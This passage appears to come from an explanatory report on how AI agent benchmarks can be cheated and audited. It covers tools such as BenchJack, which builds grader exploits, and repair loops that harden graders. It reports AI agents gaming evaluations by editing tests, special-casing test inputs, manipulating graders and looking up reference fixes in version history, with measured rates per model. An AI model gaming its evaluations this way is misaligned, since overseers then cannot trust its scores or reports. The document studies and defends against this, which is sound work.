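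Srivastava and colleagues compare this with training a model directly on the test questions of MATH, which raised the model's score from 52.4% to 97.8%. They argue that models can improve on BeyondBench only by learning real methods. The new seed rules out memorised answers, and learning the output format can explain little of the gain, since Qwen2.5-7B already used a requested format 93% of the time. But a new seed doesn't change the generator's regularities. One task is to count the even numbers in a list of 8 to 64 integers. If the generator draws the integers uniformly, a list of eight contains exactly four even numbers 27% of the time, so a model that always answered half the list's length would be right that often on lists of eight. This rule is far too weak to explain a score of 89%, but other tasks may allow more accurate shortcuts.

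Questions generated from templates can still be open to shortcuts. VSI-Bench's questions also come from templates, and training on similar questions raised a model's score almost as much without the video as with it. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026), training Qwen3-8B on data contaminated with some of a benchmark's items raised its score on other, unseen items from 51.2% to 68.9%, compared with 59.0% after training on clean data. In both BeyondBench and this experiment, a higher score on new items could come from a better method or from regularities that the old and new items share.

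To separate these, a designer can train a probe on the generator's output with the essential information missing, for example with the length of each list but none of its numbers. The generator can supply as many problems as the audit needs, so the designer can reduce noise without cross-validation. The designer can then test the full model on lists longer than any it trained on. A model that counts even numbers should still do fairly well, but one that has learned which answers are common for familiar lengths should not.

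## Estimating cheatability in benchmarks for AI agents

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a command line or a web browser, over many steps. An agent benchmark gives it a task in a software environment, and a program called the grader checks the result. SWE-bench, a well-known example, gives agents real bug reports from open-source projects and runs tests on the repaired code. The agent's output is a changed environment rather than a label that a probe could learn to predict. Many of these benchmarks are also too small to train a probe on. Terminal-Bench 2.0, for example, has only 89 command-line tasks.

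Shortcuts can also lie outside the questions. The tests may accept a faulty repair, the correct repair may be in a file that the agent can open, or the agent may be able to alter the result that the grader reads. Designers therefore search for an *exploit*, a series of actions that earns a passing grade without doing the task. They can easily confirm that an exploit works by running it and checking the score. A failed search is much weaker evidence that no exploit exists, just as a trained probe that scores near chance is weak evidence that the questions contain no shortcuts.

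*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) sets two conditions for a sound agent benchmark. The first is *task validity*, which means that an agent can complete a task if and only if it has the intended skill. A solution left in the environment violates this condition. The second is *outcome validity*, which means that the grader passes an attempt if and only if it completes the task. The benchmark fails this condition if its tests miss errors.

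### An agent that does nothing

The simplest check is to run an agent that takes no actions and returns an empty reply. Zhu and colleagues did this on τ-bench, where agents handle customer requests for an airline and a shop. Some requests are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that doesn't allow changes, and an agent passes these if the database is unchanged at the end. These requests make up 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. The do-nothing agent therefore scored 38% on the airline tasks, while an agent based on GPT-4o scored 35%.

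A score of 35% could in principle come entirely from impossible tasks, so it doesn't prove that the GPT-4o agent can complete any of the possible ones. Reporting separate scores for possible and impossible tasks would show whether it can. For impossible tasks, a stricter grader could also require the agent to refuse the request and give the right reason.

Zhu and colleagues collected problems like this from 17 widely used benchmarks, earlier studies and their own experience, and wrote the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. Its three parts cover task validity, outcome validity and reporting. For example, designers should clear out anything left from earlier tasks, keep the answers away from the agent, and write a program that solves each task to prove it is solvable. They should also look into odd patterns in trial runs, such as agents succeeding only on the hard tasks, because they may be using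 a shortcut.

Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten benchmarks and found problems with task validity in seven, problems with outcome validity in seven, and gaps in reporting in all ten. On SWE-Lancer, a software engineering benchmark, an agent could score 100% without completing any task because it could access the tests. KernelBench, which tests whether models can write fast code for graphics processors, overestimated the share of correct programs by 31 percentage points because its test inputs varied too little. Flaws can also lower scores. In the web-browser section of OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks, 13 of 46 tasks had broken because the websites had changed, and a leading agent scored 28 points too low.

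The checklist also helped repair CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit known security holes in web applications. For one type of attack, the grader looked for a sign that the agent had attempted it, without checking that the attack had worked. This flaw had raised scores by 32.5 points.

### Searching for an exploit with BenchJack

Going through a checklist by hand takes time for every new benchmark and every revision. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, automated the work with BenchJack, a system that directs a coding agent through an audit in three stages:

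1. In reconnaissance, the agent reads the benchmark's code, lists all the tasks, and finds the places where the grader uses something that the evaluated model can influence.
2. In the flaw scan, it checks the code for eight classes of flaw and records where each flaw is, how serious it is, and which tasks it affects. Standard programs for finding security problems in code help with this.
3. In exploit construction, it writes an exploit, runs it on the benchmark, and revises it to pass as many tasks as possible.

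Wang and colleagues derived the eight classes from past cases of cheating.

| Class of flaw | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Poor isolation | The agent and the grader share an environment, so the agent's changes can affect the grading |
| Answers within reach | The agent can get at the reference solution |
| Code execution in the grader | The grader runs text supplied by the agent as code |
| Manipulable judge | A language model does the grading and may follow instructions in the agent's answer |
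| Weak text matching | The grader accepts any reply that contains certain text |
| Gaps in the grading logic | The grader checks something easier than success at the task |
| Trust in untrusted output | The grader relies on a result that the agent could have written or altered |
| Excessive permissions | The agent has powers that the task doesn't require |

BenchJack's exploits must start the benchmark in the official way, use a default or minimal agent, and rely only on information and actions available to an evaluated model. Without these rules, an auditor with full control of the computer could edit the final score, which would reveal nothing about the benchmark. The rules don't apply to the search for exploits, during which BenchJack reads the grader's code. An evaluated model may have to find the same flaws without that help, although it could have seen a public benchmark's code in training.

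Wang and colleagues ran BenchJack on ten popular benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, Terminal-Bench, WebArena and OSWorld. On nine of them, its exploits got near-perfect scores without solving any tasks. On the tenth, AgentBench, the score stayed below 90% because the tasks are too varied for one exploit to cover.

BenchJack found 219 separate flaws, but this count is a poor measure of how easy the benchmarks are to cheat. Most flaws affect either one task or every task in a benchmark, so a single flaw that affects every task can matter more than dozens that each affect one. Poor isolation and reliance on untrusted output were the most common causes of the near-perfect scores.

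How exploitable a benchmark looks also depends on what the attacker knows, much as a shortcut score depends on the probe. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) told three leading models to pass tasks without solving them, but didn't show them the grader's code. At least one model succeeded on 323 of 1,968 tasks (16%). On Terminal-Bench 2.0, at least one succeeded on 13 of 89 (15%), whereas BenchJack got a near-perfect score on Terminal-Bench. The 15% better describes what a model might stumble on during a test, while BenchJack's result is closer to what a determined developer could do.

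### Repairing the grader

Wang and colleagues had a second coding agent repair the benchmarks and then ran BenchJack again. Almost all of the original exploits stopped working, but BenchJack often found new ones. One round of repairs cut the share of exploitable tasks by more than half only on AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-bench Pro. After three rounds, the share was below 10% on all four and zero on WebArena and OSWorld.

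A grader that rejects everything would also have no exploitable tasks. Zhong, Segal and colleagues therefore add a solver to their repair loop. After each repair, the solver attempts the task honestly, and they keep the repair only if the solver passes. On KernelBench, they saved computation by using the reference solution for this check, and the loop blocked a legitimate way of compiling code along with the exploits. A solver that tries varied solutions is more likely to catch such mistakes.

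Their loop used a fairly weak model, Gemini 3 Flash, and they tested the repaired graders against stronger models. On KernelBench, Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate as an attacker fell from 76% to 0%. On 77 Terminal-Bench tasks, it fell only from 39% to 17%. All KernelBench tasks in the study use the same grader, so a repair made for one protects the others, which probably explains much of the difference.

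A repaired task can still have shortcuts even if replaying the old exploit fails. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu et al., 2026) describes a SWE-bench Pro task in which an agent could find protected material in the project's version history. A repair blocked that route, but a readable copy of a hidden test remained elsewhere in the environment, and one of seven new attempts found it. Designers therefore need to rerun agents on the repaired task and read what they did.

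Some flaws require a redesign. If the agent's code runs alongside the grader, each repair may lead to another exploit. Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues (2026), in *Who Grades the Agent?*, keep the expected answers and the final decision outside any environment that the agent's code can control. They converted 180 of 202 existing tasks to this design, and its verdicts matched those of the original graders on 98.7% of agents' attempts. They then attacked the converted tasks with agents that could read the grading code but not the answers. The new design rejected 75% of these attempts. Most of the rest exploited weak tests carried over from the original tasks, which isolating the grader does not fix.

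### A shortcut that breaks no rule

A secure grader also can't detect a shortcut that the rules allow, such as the one described earlier for PostTrainBench. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent web access and one of four small language models, which the agent has to train to score as high as possible on one of seven target benchmarks. The small models have been trained to predict text but not to follow instructions.

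The agent is not allowed to train on the test data, change the evaluation code or submit a different model. A language model checks for violations, and any run it flags gets the untrained model's score. In one set of newly tested agents, it flagged the use of test data 23 times. Claude Opus 4.6 received 12 of those flags in 84 runs and also had the highest overall score, 23.2%.

The leading agents mostly used distillation, training the small model on a stronger model's written reasoning, which no rule forbids. Goel points out that the alternatives are difficult within the limits. Reinforcement learning on a model of this size is hard to fit into the ten hours allowed on one processor, and some targets would need a second model to judge the answers during training. A large part of the score therefore depends on finding the newest strong model with published reasoning.

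Rank and colleagues consider distillation a normal part of the task. They expect an agent will probably need distillation, reinforcement learning or a new method to match the models' official instruction-trained versions, which score 51.1%. Copying a stronger model is reasonable if the benchmark is meant to show whether an agent can carry out a standard training project. But it is a shortcut if the score is meant to show progress towards AI that improves itself, because the strongest model has nothing stronger to copy. A designer could measure how much scores depend on such copying by banning training data from stronger models and seeing how far the scores fall.

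Adding a few solved examples to the prompt raises the small models' scores without any training. They average 7.5% when they receive most questions without examples, and 18.1% with the examples. The best agent scored only about five points higher than that. Rank and colleagues acknowledge that much of the early improvement can come from teaching the models to follow instructions and use the right answer format.

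Designers can look for permitted shortcuts by asking how someone would raise the score with the least effort. Goel suggests asking experts who improve models on similar tasks, or giving a coding agent the benchmark's code and data and asking it for strategies.

### Whether models use the flaws

A benchmark may have an exploit that models never use. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured how often models cheat when cheating is the only way to pass. They took coding tasks from SWE-bench and LiveCodeBench and changed the tests to contradict the instructions. For example, the instructions might describe a function that recognises prime numbers, while a test requires it to classify 7 as not prime. They told the models to follow the instructions and not to change the tests, so a model that passes a task has cheated.

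GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks in which one test had a wrong expected value, but only 2.9% of the equivalent LiveCodeBench tasks. It passed 54% of the SWE-bench tasks in which two tests contradicted each other. Some models edited the tests, while others wrote code that detected the test and returned a special answer for it.

Small changes in the set-up had large effects on how often models cheated. On the contradictory LiveCodeBench tasks, stricter instructions cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1%. On the contradictory SWE-bench tasks, letting models stop and report a problem cut GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9%, but helped much less with Claude Opus 4.1. Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero but also lowered scores on the ordinary tasks.

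These rates don't transfer to ordinary benchmarks. A model doesn't need to cheat to pass a task it can solve honestly, and the models in this experiment could see the tests and submit up to ten attempts. The rates are more useful for comparing models or instructions under the same conditions.

In 2025, Hamin and Edelman, writing for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at NIST, the US standards institute, described how the center looked for cheating in its ordinary evaluations. It searched the logs with a language model, and people then checked the results. Hamin and Edelman distinguish *solution contamination*, where an agent finds information that improperly reveals the answer, from *grader gaming*, where it satisfies the grader without doing the intended task. According to NIST's *Background* to the findings, both count as cheating even if the model broke no stated rule,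 because the score no longer measures what the evaluator intended.

| Benchmark | Type of cheating | Logs with a success due to cheating (at least) |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (security puzzles) | solution contamination | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | solution contamination | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | grader gaming | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, internal version | grader gaming | 4.8% |

These averages combine models with different rates. All five cases of grader gaming that CAISI found on SWE-bench Verified came from o4-mini, a rate of 1% for that model on the 498 tasks. Unsuccessful attempts were much more common. Each of the 14 models tested on Cybench tried at least once to guess the secret string that serves as the answer, but none succeeded.

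### What an exploit implies about honest scores

BenchJack got a near-perfect score on SWE-bench Verified without solving any tasks, yet CAISI found successful cheating in only about 0.3% of its logs for the same benchmark. An exploit's existence is arguably weak evidence about the scores of models that nobody has told to cheat. Evaluators can also remove cheated passes. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that every model analysed sometimes tried to cheat on security tasks. But AISI staff read the transcripts by hand, and as far as they know, no successful cheating has affected the institute's published results.

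This objection is right about many individual scores, but the rate of cheating can change quickly. Luo and colleagues checked passing attempts on SWE-bench Pro and counted a task as cheated if any passing attempt at it involved deliberate cheating. In most cases, the agent found the original fix in the project's version history.

| Model | Passed tasks compared | Share with cheating |
|---|---|---|
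| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49 | 24% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 49 | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36 | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 | 104 | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 68% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0% |

Access to the version history and the internet may have differed between these runs, so Luo and colleagues don't attribute the recent drop to better model behavior. The sets of tasks also differ, because Fable 5.1 failed many of the tasks on which Fable 5 had cheated, and its count excludes failed tasks. But this explains only a small part of the drop, because Fable 5 had cheated on 67% of the 36 tasks that Fable 5.1 passed.

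A designer who had tested only GPT-5.1 could have dismissed the flaw as harmless, but it would have badly distorted the results for GPT-5.6 Sol. It would also have made comparisons between the two models unfair, since a model that ignores the shortcut is at a disadvantage to one that uses it. The result for GPT-6 Astra suggests that a strong model can pass many of these tasks without cheating. An exploit's score is therefore best read as a warning of how much scores could rise without the skill being tested, and designers need transcripts to find out how much cheating has actually raised them.

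A count of cheated passes doesn't measure how much cheating raised a score, because a model that looked up a fix might have been able to write it on its own. Running the model again with the shortcut closed is a better test. *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* (Jain, 2026), from the coding-tool company Cursor, found that 63% of Claude Opus 4.8 Max's successes on SWE-bench Pro used a fix the model had looked up. The model's score dropped sharply when Cursor hid the version history and restricted internet access.

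Blocking internet access can also prevent honest work, such as installing software or reading documentation. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* therefore sets different limits for different tasks. CAISI now runs its coding evaluations offline but allows software installation and access to a list of approved sites in its security evaluations. It also wants benchmark designers to publish such limits. CAISI had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while others ran it without, and learned of the difference only by reading their transcripts.
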